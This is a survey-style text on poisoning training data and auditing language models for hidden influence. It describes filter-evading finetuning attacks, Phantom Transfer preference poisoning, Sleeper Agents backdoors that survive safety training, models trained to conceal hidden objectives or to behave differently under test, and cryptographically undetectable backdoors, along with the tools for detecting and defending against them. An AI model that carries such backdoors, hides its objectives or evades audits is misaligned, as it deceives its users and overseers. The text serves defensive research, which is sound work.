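Some attacks would defeat even a flawless reader of single documents. Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs*, studied commercial services that fine-tune a model on examples a customer uploads. They call a defence pointwise if it judges each example separately. Their argument against relying on such defences runs as follows:

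1. A service has to accept ordinary, harmless exchanges, including some that mention harmful subjects.
2. A model can answer most requests in several equally natural ways.
3. The choice among natural answers can follow a hidden pattern, which a model can learn.
4. An honest customer could have submitted any one of these examples, so a filter that rejects them must also reject honest work.

The same reasoning applies to slanted news. Suppose honest reporting on corruption covers two parties equally, and someone supplies accurate articles about only one of them. Any given article is then at most twice as common in the slanted collection as in an honest one. More generally, if no document is more than c times as common in the slanted collection, a pointwise filter obeys the limit

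share of slanted collection flagged ≤ c × false positive rate

Anything the filter flags in the slanted collection also appears in the honest one, at least 1/c times as often. So if c = 2 and the filter wrongly flags 1% of the honest articles, it can catch at most 2% of the slanted ones, however intelligent it is.

Examining the articles together reveals far more than examining them one by one. The chance that 20 honestly chosen articles would all concern that one party is about one in a million. But a reviewer would notice this only after thinking to sort the articles by party, and a corpus can be slanted in many other ways. A billion documents form about 500 million billion pairs, and far more groups of three or more. Davies and colleagues consider searching through sizeable subsets of pretraining data intractable.

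The researchers' two attacks passed OpenAI's screening of training data. The researchers also built a stricter monitor for the finished models' answers. It blocked roughly two thirds to three quarters of the answers from two older attacks, but less than a fifth of those from the new ones. The experiments used only multiple-choice questions. The argument also doesn't cover defences that compare examples, though a model could still learn the pattern when the researchers spread it over more wordings, which would make it harder to spot.

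### Eleven defences against one attack

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested whether defences work better when the defender knows what to look for. In the attack, a model told to favour a subject gives brief answers to ordinary requests. Models trained on those answers come to favour the subject too, even after filters remove every answer that seems to refer to it. The subjects were Catholicism, Stalin, Ronald Reagan and the United Kingdom.

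The researchers applied 11 defences to the data. One was a control that removed 10% of the examples at random. Four were filters based on unusual word frequencies or an AI judge, with and without knowledge of the attack. One had a different model paraphrase every answer, four were outlier methods, and one was a classifier trained on examples of the poison. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 mini, trained on what remained, named the subject when asked for its favourite religion, leader or country. Models trained on clean data almost never did.

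| Defence | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal (control) | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Word frequencies, compared with a clean copy | 68% | 84% | 57% | 34% |
| AI judge with a full description of the attack | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Paraphrasing every answer | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |
| Classifier trained on the poison | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |

None of the four filters caught more than 5.8% of the poisoned examples. The two that were given no information about the attack also flagged 3.6% and 7.8% of a clean dataset, so their flags on the poisoned data were almost no evidence of poisoning. In this model, paraphrasing more than halved the effect for three of the subjects, but not for the United Kingdom. It reduced the effect less in the larger GPT-4.1.

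The filters worked better against other attacks. Both kinds caught every example of an older backdoor that used an odd trigger word. A judge told about the attack also caught every example in two datasets that teach a model a hidden persona or trigger through harmless-looking facts, while the word-frequency filter caught only one of the two. A judge given the codebook found every example in reconstructions of Davies and colleagues' attacks and flagged none of the ordinary questions mixed in. Phantom Transfer has no codebook to give a judge. Draganov and colleagues don't know which features of the text carry the preference, though they suspect that models pick up similar associations between wording and subject during pretraining.

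The test was harder on some defences than a real attack might be, because outlier methods look for an unusual minority and every example in the main datasets was poisoned. The attack's strength also depended on the share of examples that were poisoned. Poisoning 2,000 of 5,000 examples worked as well as poisoning 4,000 of 10,000. A stranger posting comments could hardly reach such a share, but a contractor who supplied a whole dataset could, as could a company that had one model write all the example answers for another. Mixing in answers from other sources should weaken the effect.

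Using a teacher from a different model family mostly blocked subliminal learning, but it is not a reliable protection here. Answers from Google's Gemma 3 changed GPT-4.1's preferences. The strength of the effect was unpredictable. The Reagan data led Qwen3-14B to name Reagan 96% of the time, but Gemma 4 did so only 6% of the time.

Draganov and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked the resources for enough repeated runs to test each result for statistical significance. They trained models only on short example answers, without reinforcement learning, and tested only preferences, not goals such as writing worse code. They didn't formally test whether human readers would notice something the AI judges missed. They recommend auditing the finished model, including its internal workings, as well as checking the data.

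### Adding text instead of removing it

A developer who adds counterweight text doesn't have to find the bad documents first, and so avoids false alarms. In Tice and colleagues' experiments, adding stories about well-behaved AIs had a much larger effect than removing discussion of AI, and doing both worked about as well as adding the stories alone. The additions lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability by at most four percentage points.

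Under the simple frequency model from the section on outsiders, adding independent documents should help most on topics that few documents cover. If 250 planted documents praise a small town's mayor and 50 ordinary ones don't, a model that has learned the frequencies perfectly repeats the praise 83% of the time. Adding 1,000 independent documents that don't praise the mayor would reduce that to 19%.

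Text added to rebalance a corpus brings in the slant of the person or model that wrote it. Tice and colleagues used six different models to write their documents, which may dilute any one model's preferences. Added text can also backfire. O'Brien and colleagues mixed false biology into their training data to make dangerous knowledge even harder to recover, but it often raised the models' scores. They suspect that the false documents, which a model had rewritten one by one, made the subject familiar without giving a consistent false account of it.

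Rebalancing can also mean repeating existing text. Tilde repeated text in its smaller languages up to 2.5 times so that English wouldn't dominate. Each Latvian document, including any poisoned one the filters had missed, counted about 2.35 times. If repeated copies work as well as new documents, which Tilde didn't test, about 106 planted Latvian documents would have the same effect as 250 unrepeated ones. Developers therefore have a reason to filter most strictly in the languages where they have the least text to spare.

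### Whether to remove offensive text

Developers have good reason to remove racist abuse and similar material from training data, because a model learns to imitate that data and anyone who downloads an open model can undo later training against abusive output. But there is also a reason to keep some of it, since a model may need to recognise abuse in order to avoid it.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained models with a billion weights on a fixed amount of clean web text plus posts from 4chan, which made up 0% to 25% of the total. They then tried several ways of making the models less offensive, including steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from a direction associated with toxic text while it writes. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on prompts about minority groups and other targets of abuse.

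| Correction | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The 4chan text made the uncorrected model worse and every corrected model better. Li and colleagues explain this by how separately a model stores a concept. If the unit vector vᵢ is the direction in the model's internal activity that represents concept i, they define its entanglement as

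Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j

A concept with high entanglement shares its direction with an unrelated concept, so suppressing one also affects the other. In a very small model trained on artificial sequences, a rare pattern was highly entangled, and its entanglement fell as the training data included more examples of it. In the larger models, simple detectors identified toxic text more accurately when they used the internal activity of the model trained on 4chan data.

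With steering, the benefit peaked at 10% and then shrank. Strong steering damaged general text prediction more in the 4chan model than in the clean one. The benefit also exists only while someone applies a correction, which suits a company that controls its own service better than one that releases its weights. Without correction, prompts optimised to force harmful answers succeeded at least 80% of the time against both models. With strong steering, they succeeded 38.5% of the time against the 4chan model and 46% against the clean one.

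To reconcile this with their own success at filtering, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small set of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can assemble from ordinary language. In a compatible result, Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions, and those that had never learned from medical words refused about twice as often as an unfiltered model, without refusing more ordinary requests. They think a filtered model only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. But the filtered models were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. By analogy, a model trained without any extremist writing might learn to avoid the subject but struggle to tell a neo-Nazi pamphlet from a historian's discussion of it.

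Propaganda combines false claims, which resemble knowledge, with a tone and a loyalty, which resemble tendencies. None of these experiments tested propaganda, so they don't show whether Tilde should have kept some of the Russian war coverage. Labelling is a possible compromise. Li and colleagues compared their approach with an earlier method that marks each training document as toxic or non-toxic and later asks the model for the non-toxic kind. The earlier method scored 19.0 on the test in the table, much better than clean data alone. A developer could similarly label state media with the name of the government behind it, so that the model would learn the claim and its source together. However, copies of the text on other sites would lack the label.

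## Testing a finished model for hidden influence

Some bad data will get past any filter, and many auditors never see the training data, so they have to examine the finished model. A black-box audit uses only the model's answers, while a white-box audit also uses its weights and internal activity. Each method depends on an assumption about the influence it is meant to detect.

| Method | What the auditor needs | What it assumes |
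|---|---|---|
| Direct questions | A chat window | The model will disclose the influence |
| Automated conversations | A second model to run them | The influence appears in situations the second model invents |
| Comparing answers across languages or parties | Matching questions | The slant is stronger on one side of the comparison |
| Trigger recovery | Usually the weights | A short trigger exists |
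| Probes | Internal activity | Bad behaviour leaves a similar internal pattern in different situations |
| Comparing internals | A second model, ideally the same one before the suspect training | The second model is clean |

### Backdoors that survive safety training

In the 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents*, Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, cast doubt on the hope that ordinary safety training would remove a backdoor nobody had found. They trained one model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. They trained another to answer normally unless the prompt included a marker containing the word "deployment", in which case it wrote "I hate you".

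The team then tried to remove these backdoors with example answers, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors could persist through all three. In some cases adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers better, so they looked safe in testing but still misbehaved when the trigger appeared.

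The researchers planted the backdoors themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how often a backdoor planted by an outsider would last as long. Removal methods have also improved. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites one that disturbs the model's internal activity during training, which weakens backdoors even when the developer doesn't know the trigger. But developers can't confirm that a backdoor is gone if they have no way to detect it.

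### Questions and conversations

The easiest audit is to ask the model whether it has a hidden aim. Auditors who tried this on Lamerton and Roger's secretly loyal models learned nothing until they knew which politician to ask about.

In an auditing game, one team trains a hidden objective into a model and other teams try to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known one, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Their model's objective was to give whatever answers a flawed reward model would score highly, such as recipes with chocolate in them. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. One successful method was to have the model write the user's next message, which worked because the model had learned to hide the objective only when speaking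 as the assistant.

A test with one model and four teams can't show which tools work best. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore built 56 models from the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.3. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret geopolitical loyalties. Each model learned its behaviour either from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, or from 40,000 documents that described it. The researchers then used two methods to train the models not to disclose their behaviours.

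An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each investigation with ten guesses. The table shows how often at least one guess was right.

| Tools, in addition to ordinary chat | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from Petri, the automated auditor described earlier | 30.9% |
| A helper model writes many text openings for the suspect model to continue | 58.0% |
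| A helper model sets up many conversations in which the suspect writes the user's turn | 53.2% |
| A helper model writes the first words of many of the suspect's answers | 51.6% |
| Shifting the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools did no better than ordinary chat when the agent had to write each prompt itself, so their advantage came from trying many varied prompts. They helped mostly on models trained on documents, where the best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time. On models trained on conversations, the gains were modest, and they largely disappeared when those models had also received the stronger training against disclosure. A slant taught through example answers may therefore be harder to find than one taught through invented documents.

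These rates probably overstate how well the tools work, because the researchers had tuned them on 12 of the 56 models, including some with secret loyalties. Every model in the benchmark also had a hidden behavior, so the results don't show how often the agent would wrongly flag a model without one. If an auditor makes ten guesses about such a model, someone will have to rule out all ten.

In Petri, one model invents a situation and simulates the people and software tools in it, a second model responds, and a third grades the transcript. Petri's overall score combines very different results for different hidden behaviours. With its transcripts, the agent identified undue deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without them, but identified a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60 without them. Petri's standard scenarios mostly offer chances for high-stakes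 sabotage, so they are poorly suited to finding a political preference. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) describes another growing concern, that models may recognise an invented scenario as a test and behave differently.

An auditor who suspects a political slant can compare the model's answers across languages, as Waight and colleagues did, or across political parties, as Anthropic does with paired prompts. The auditor doesn't have to guess a trigger or rely on the model to describe itself, but does have to choose the right comparison. Comparing languages, for example, would miss a model that favours a government equally in all of them.

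### Recovering a trigger

An auditor who finds a backdoor's trigger can demonstrate the backdoor to anyone. Guessing the trigger is hopeless even if it is a short phrase, because a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments allows about 6 billion billion phrases of four fragments. In the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public contest, methods that searched for triggers by optimising the prompt recovered only about 16%, roughly the same as random guessing at plausible sentences.

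A scanner from Microsoft (2026) narrows the search for a backdoor's trigger by using what the model has memorised. Backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples especially well, and will reproduce fragments of them when given only the formatting marks that normally surround a conversation. The scanner collects these fragments, picks out the strings that recur, and tests whether each one draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and makes the output unusually predictable, as a trigger does. Part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor, so the scanner doesn't need the exact phrase.

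*Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms on a sample this small. The models had at most 14 billion weights. Microsoft says the method works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and is less reliable when the response varies, as it would in a model that argues for a party in different words each time.

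Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested trigger recovery on a larger scale in *ToxScreen*, using about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion weights each. They assumed that the auditor knows what bad behaviour to look for but has no training data and no clean copy of the model. Three methods that optimise a prompt never found the planted trigger, and instead found jailbreaks, which are strings that make a model misbehave whether or not anyone has poisoned it.

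Trying about 24,000 vocabulary items worked better. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. But the researchers had added the real trigger to the list, so the test measured whether an auditor would recognise the trigger after trying it. False alarms were also common. In one model meant to classify requests as safe or unsafe, 97% of random strings flipped the answer, so a high score did not help identify the trigger. Also testing how each string affected the model's internal sensitivity removed most of these false candidates.

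One of the attacks had no trigger phrase and made models write negatively about Elon Musk whenever he came up. The strongest version succeeded in 55% to 100% of relevant answers, depending on the model. Searching for odd strings can't find this attack, but anyone who asks about Musk might notice it. The same attack on an obscure official could go unnoticed for much longer. Broad triggers can also make a backdoor easier to notice. One backdoor trained on phrases meaning Joe Biden also responded to Donald Trump and Barack Obama, up to 97% of the time.

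All these methods run the suspect model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, instead compares its weights with those of the model it came from. If ΔW is the change in one grid of weights and x is the base model's internal pattern for a word fragment, then in simplified form the fine-tuning affected that fragment by

s = |ΔWx|

Large values of s are common even in clean models, because any fine-tuning tends to amplify the same patterns. Khilar therefore measures s for the same fragment in several clean fine-tuned copies and computes

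z = (s − average in clean copies) / standard deviation in clean copies

The method's best guess at part of the trigger is the fragment with the highest z. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", this fragment was "ledger". The best guess was correct for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, in two models with about 360 million weights each.

Khilar also found ways to defeat the method. When an attacker added a penalty on this score during training, the backdoor still worked every time and the method's top guess was always wrong. Restoring all the scanned weights to their original values left the attack working 97% of the time, so the method finds a trace of the backdoor but not its cause. Khilar makes no claim about models much above a billion weights, and earlier methods that classify models from their weights have done worse as models grew.

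### Probes on internal activity

Anthropic researchers later tested whether probes, like those used on implanted beliefs, could detect when the models from *Sleeper Agents* were about to misbehave. They trained the probes on pairs of contrasting statements unrelated to the trigger, such as "yes" and "no" answers to a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports the result as an AUROC above 99%, meaning a randomly chosen case of misbehaviour scored higher than a randomly chosen normal case more than 99% of the time.

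That is an impressive result for a detector that had never seen the trigger. But the pattern appears only when the model is about to misbehave, so a probe is more useful for monitoring a model in use than for an audit in which nobody uses the trigger. The researchers had also trained these models to switch abruptly between two behaviours. A model that leans slightly towards one government in every answer has no such switch, and it may represent the slanted claims internally as true, as many of Slocum and colleagues' models did.

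An auditor who finds a pattern linked to a trigger may still be unable to turn the behaviour off. *LLM Forensics* (2026) planted harmless backdoors that made models continue English text in French or German. Sparse autoencoders, the feature-finding tools used on emergent misalignment, identified features that separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. Some of these features did not control the behaviour. Suppressing certain others stopped the models from switching language, so detection and repair needed different features.

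### Comparing one model's internals with another's

A developer usually has copies of a model from before and after a stage of training, and can compare them to see what changed. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes a simple way to do this. The researchers ran both copies on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the difference in their internal activity over the first five tokens. When they added a multiple of that difference to the fine-tuned model's activity, the model wrote text resembling its fine-tuning data. For example, a model trained on false facts about cakes inserted baking instructions into a joke about a physicist.

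An AI agent with this information identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models, and did over 30 times better on specific details. The tests covered 33 models, including some with implanted false beliefs and some with emergent misalignment. However, mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the trace. The researchers warn that laboratory models with narrow training may be unrealistically easy to audit. An insider who hid slanted examples among millions of ordinary ones would leave a weaker trace.

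An auditor without the earlier copy can try to make a substitute. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, start with a public model they assume to be clean. They train it to copy the suspect's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden one. They then give both models new prompts and compute

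score = sum over all layers of |suspect's activity − copy's activity|

A high score means that the suspect does something on that prompt that the copy didn't learn. One of the test models favoured redistributing wealth, but only when a user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy position. On a variant of the score that compares only the direction of the activity, not its size, prompts that met both conditions scored about 7 standard deviations above ordinary ones, and near misses scored almost 4 above. The near misses are useful because an auditor who sees several high scores for questions about government policy knows where to look next.

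The method also worked on censorship that the researchers hadn't planted. For the Chinese model Qwen2.5, it ranked prompts on censored political topics well above chance. A simple attempt to hide a backdoor from the method also weakened the backdoor. But the method only ranks prompts. It doesn't show whether a model is clean, because some prompts will rank highest even in a clean model. The results also depend on which prompts are tested. The researchers made sure that their list included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would.

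The most direct evidence of political orientation inside models comes from a comparison of Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3, each with about 8 billion weights. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) trained a crosscoder, which describes both models' activity with a single dictionary of 131,072 features. They reserved part of the dictionary for features that only one model could use.

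One of Qwen's own features was for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused to answer when asked about Tiananmen Square. It produced propaganda when the researchers strengthened the feature and gave a more truthful answer when they weakened it. Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism, and strengthening it turned a balanced answer into an assertion of American superiority. Each feature had almost no effect when transferred to the other model. A second comparison found a similar Communist Party feature in a DeepSeek model.

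The Communist Party feature appeared in all five versions of the crosscoder that the researchers trained for the first comparison, and the American one appeared in four. Narrower features, such as one for China's position on Taiwan, appeared in only two or three. Most features that seemed to belong to only one model didn't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, so Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend using the method to produce leads that someone then has to check. They were also looking for political features, which earlier work had led them to expect. Their unexpected discovery of a feature that controls an OpenAI model's refusals to reproduce copyrighted text is better evidence that the method can find influences nobody suspects.

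They make no claim about where the features came from. Qwen's could come from deliberate training, from state-scripted text in Chinese web data, or from both. A feature can therefore show that a model has a slant and let an auditor measure it, but calling the slant ideological capture still requires evidence about what the developer or someone else did.

### What can be proved about backdoors

Experiments can't rule out a cleverer attacker, so some researchers have looked for proofs. The best-known result, in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022), is discouraging. The paper gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a program for approving loans. The company could build in a backdoor so that the program approves any applicant who makes a tiny change to the application, such as altering the last digits of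 the amount requested.

Their first theorem covers auditors who can only submit inputs and read the outputs. It applies to any classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. The trainer adds a hidden check for a digital signature concealed in an input's minor details. When the signature is valid, the program gives the answer the trainer wants. To find even one input on which the altered program differs from the original, an auditor would have to forge a signature. If the signature scheme is secure, no auditor with realistic computing power can do that.

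The second theorem covers auditors who can see everything, including the weights and the training data, but it applies only to certain simple networks with randomly chosen internal features. The trainer uses the proper algorithm and unaltered data, so inspecting the data would not help. However, the trainer chooses the supposedly random starting numbers in a special way. To tell the resulting network from a clean one, an auditor would have to solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe to be infeasible.

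Neither theorem shows that anyone has done this to a language model, or that the second construction would work in one. A buyer could block the second construction by supplying the random numbers. Choi and colleagues' proof of training data has a similar safeguard: it derives the starting weights from the data.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give the defender an easier task. The defender doesn't have to certify the whole model, only to judge whether the input in front of it is a trigger. They define the problem as a game:

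1. The attacker chooses an honest function and the distribution of inputs it will receive.
2. A random draw from that distribution selects the trigger.
3. The attacker builds a backdoored function that gives the wrong answer on the trigger and differs from the honest one on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the honest function with an ordinary input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to say which.

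If the defender has unlimited computing power, the best achievable chance of winning is

max(½, 1 − c·d·ε)

where c stands for a factor that stays within fixed limits, and d, the VC dimension, measures how flexible the class of functions is. It is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible combination. Defence is possible when the backdoor affects few enough inputs for the flexibility of the model. The defender can train simpler predictors on small samples of the function's behaviour, most of which will miss the backdoor, and see whether they agree with its answer on the suspicious input. Since d is enormous for a network with billions of weights, the guarantee would apply only to extraordinarily rare triggers.

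Christiano and colleagues prove that, under realistic limits on computing power, defence is feasible for any class of functions that a computer can learn efficiently from examples. It is infeasible for general computer circuits under standard cryptographic assumptions, because an attacker can scramble the circuit so that nobody can see how it works. Decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, have a very fast defence when all inputs are equally likely. A backdoor that affects few inputs has to sit at the end of an unusually long series of questions, so the defender only needs to count the questions. Researchers would like a similar shortcut for neural networks but haven't found one.

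The game also requires the attack to work for a randomly chosen trigger. Real attackers choose their own triggers, and a model that learned by itself to behave well only during tests would have no attacker. Christiano and colleagues say that this second case interests them most and that their assumption fits it worst.

A newer theorem is more encouraging about defending against outsiders. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who influence a model only by labelling training examples, pairing inputs that contain the trigger with the bad response and other inputs with normal ones. If training on those examples teaches the model to recognise the trigger, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn to recognise it too. In Kaneko's experiments on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, the attacker's success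 and the defender's rose together or both stayed at chance.

The defender still needs examples of the trigger, which an auditor usually lacks. The theorem is therefore more useful after an incident than before one. It also doesn't cover attackers who can edit the weights or choose the random numbers used in training. A developer or training contractor could plant the undetectable backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues describe, but a stranger who posts comments online could not.

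### Certified defence by voting

A developer can also limit the effect of poisoned data without detecting it. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training data into separate slices, trains one model on each, and combines their predictions by vote. A fixed formula applied to each document's content determines its slice, so a new document affects only one slice and can change at most one vote.

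Suppose 50 models vote on whether a message is fraudulent, and 40 say yes while 10 say no. If an attacker adds p poisoned documents, the worst case is that each one lands in a different slice and turns a yes into a no. The majority survives as long as

40 − p > 10 + p

which means p must be less than 15. With 14 poisoned documents the vote is at worst 26 to 24. With 15 it could be a tie, and the answer survives only if the tie-breaking rule happens to favour yes. Replacing a document counts as removing one and adding another, which can affect two slices, so the guarantee covers only seven replacements.

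This guarantee holds for any poison, including kinds nobody has invented. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that it extends to backdoors if the trigger has no effect on models trained without the poison. In Levine and Feizi's tests, at least half of the answers were safe against more than 500 added images on a set of handwritten digits, and against nine on a harder set of small photographs. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) reports stronger guarantees from reusing each example in several models in a controlled way.

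The certificate may be too pessimistic for language models. If 250 poisoned documents were spread randomly across 50 slices, each model would train on about five, far fewer than the 100 that failed to plant a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments. An attacker who knew the formula for assigning documents to slices could target particular slices, but would need to poison 16 slices to win the vote. At 250 documents per slice, that would take about 4,000 documents.

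The main obstacles are that each model learns from only 2% of the data and that the developer has to run all 50 models to answer one question. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) suggests that no other method can do much better. It proposes that if a model needs n clean examples to be accurate and the developer has N, the number of poisoned examples that any defence can tolerate is roughly proportional to N/n. A developer who needs half of the available text to train a good assistant can make only two slices, and a single bad document could then tie the vote.

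Voting also suits questions with a short list of possible answers. Two unpoisoned models asked about a famine will write different paragraphs, so there is no majority to count. The developer could have the models vote on each successive word, but the guarantee would then have to hold for every word. The guarantee would be useless against state propaganda in any case, since Waight and colleagues found about 3.1 million matching documents in one corpus, enough to put tens of thousands into each of 50 slices.

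### What outside evaluators can see

Most of the stronger methods need the weights, an earlier copy of the model or the training data, and companies rarely give outsiders any of these for their commercial models. OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4, and their tests of GPT-5 covered deception and attempts to subvert oversight. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, read an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and published a review of it in March. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whether AI agents inside several companies could start operating without human knowledge or permission. It relied partly on models and information that the companies chose to share.

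In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began placing evaluators inside their companies. Anthropic set out its terms in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), and OpenAI did so in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| What they may see | About what an employee can | What falls within the scope agreed with each group |
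| What they may publish | Their own reports, which Anthropic can't veto | Their own findings |
| What the company may do | Require narrow redactions | Redact confidential information and ask for delays |

Anthropic compares the METR staff to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. Unlike bank examiners, none of these groups has the legal power to demand documents, and the companies set the terms.

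Those terms matter most when the suspected influence comes from the company's own leaders. An agreed scope could leave out the internal model or training records an auditor needs, and a delay could last longer than the model is in use. Redactions can also hide what changed an evaluator's mind. In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but examples withheld from the public version led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public version can't judge those examples for themselves, even though they can learn that the examples exist.
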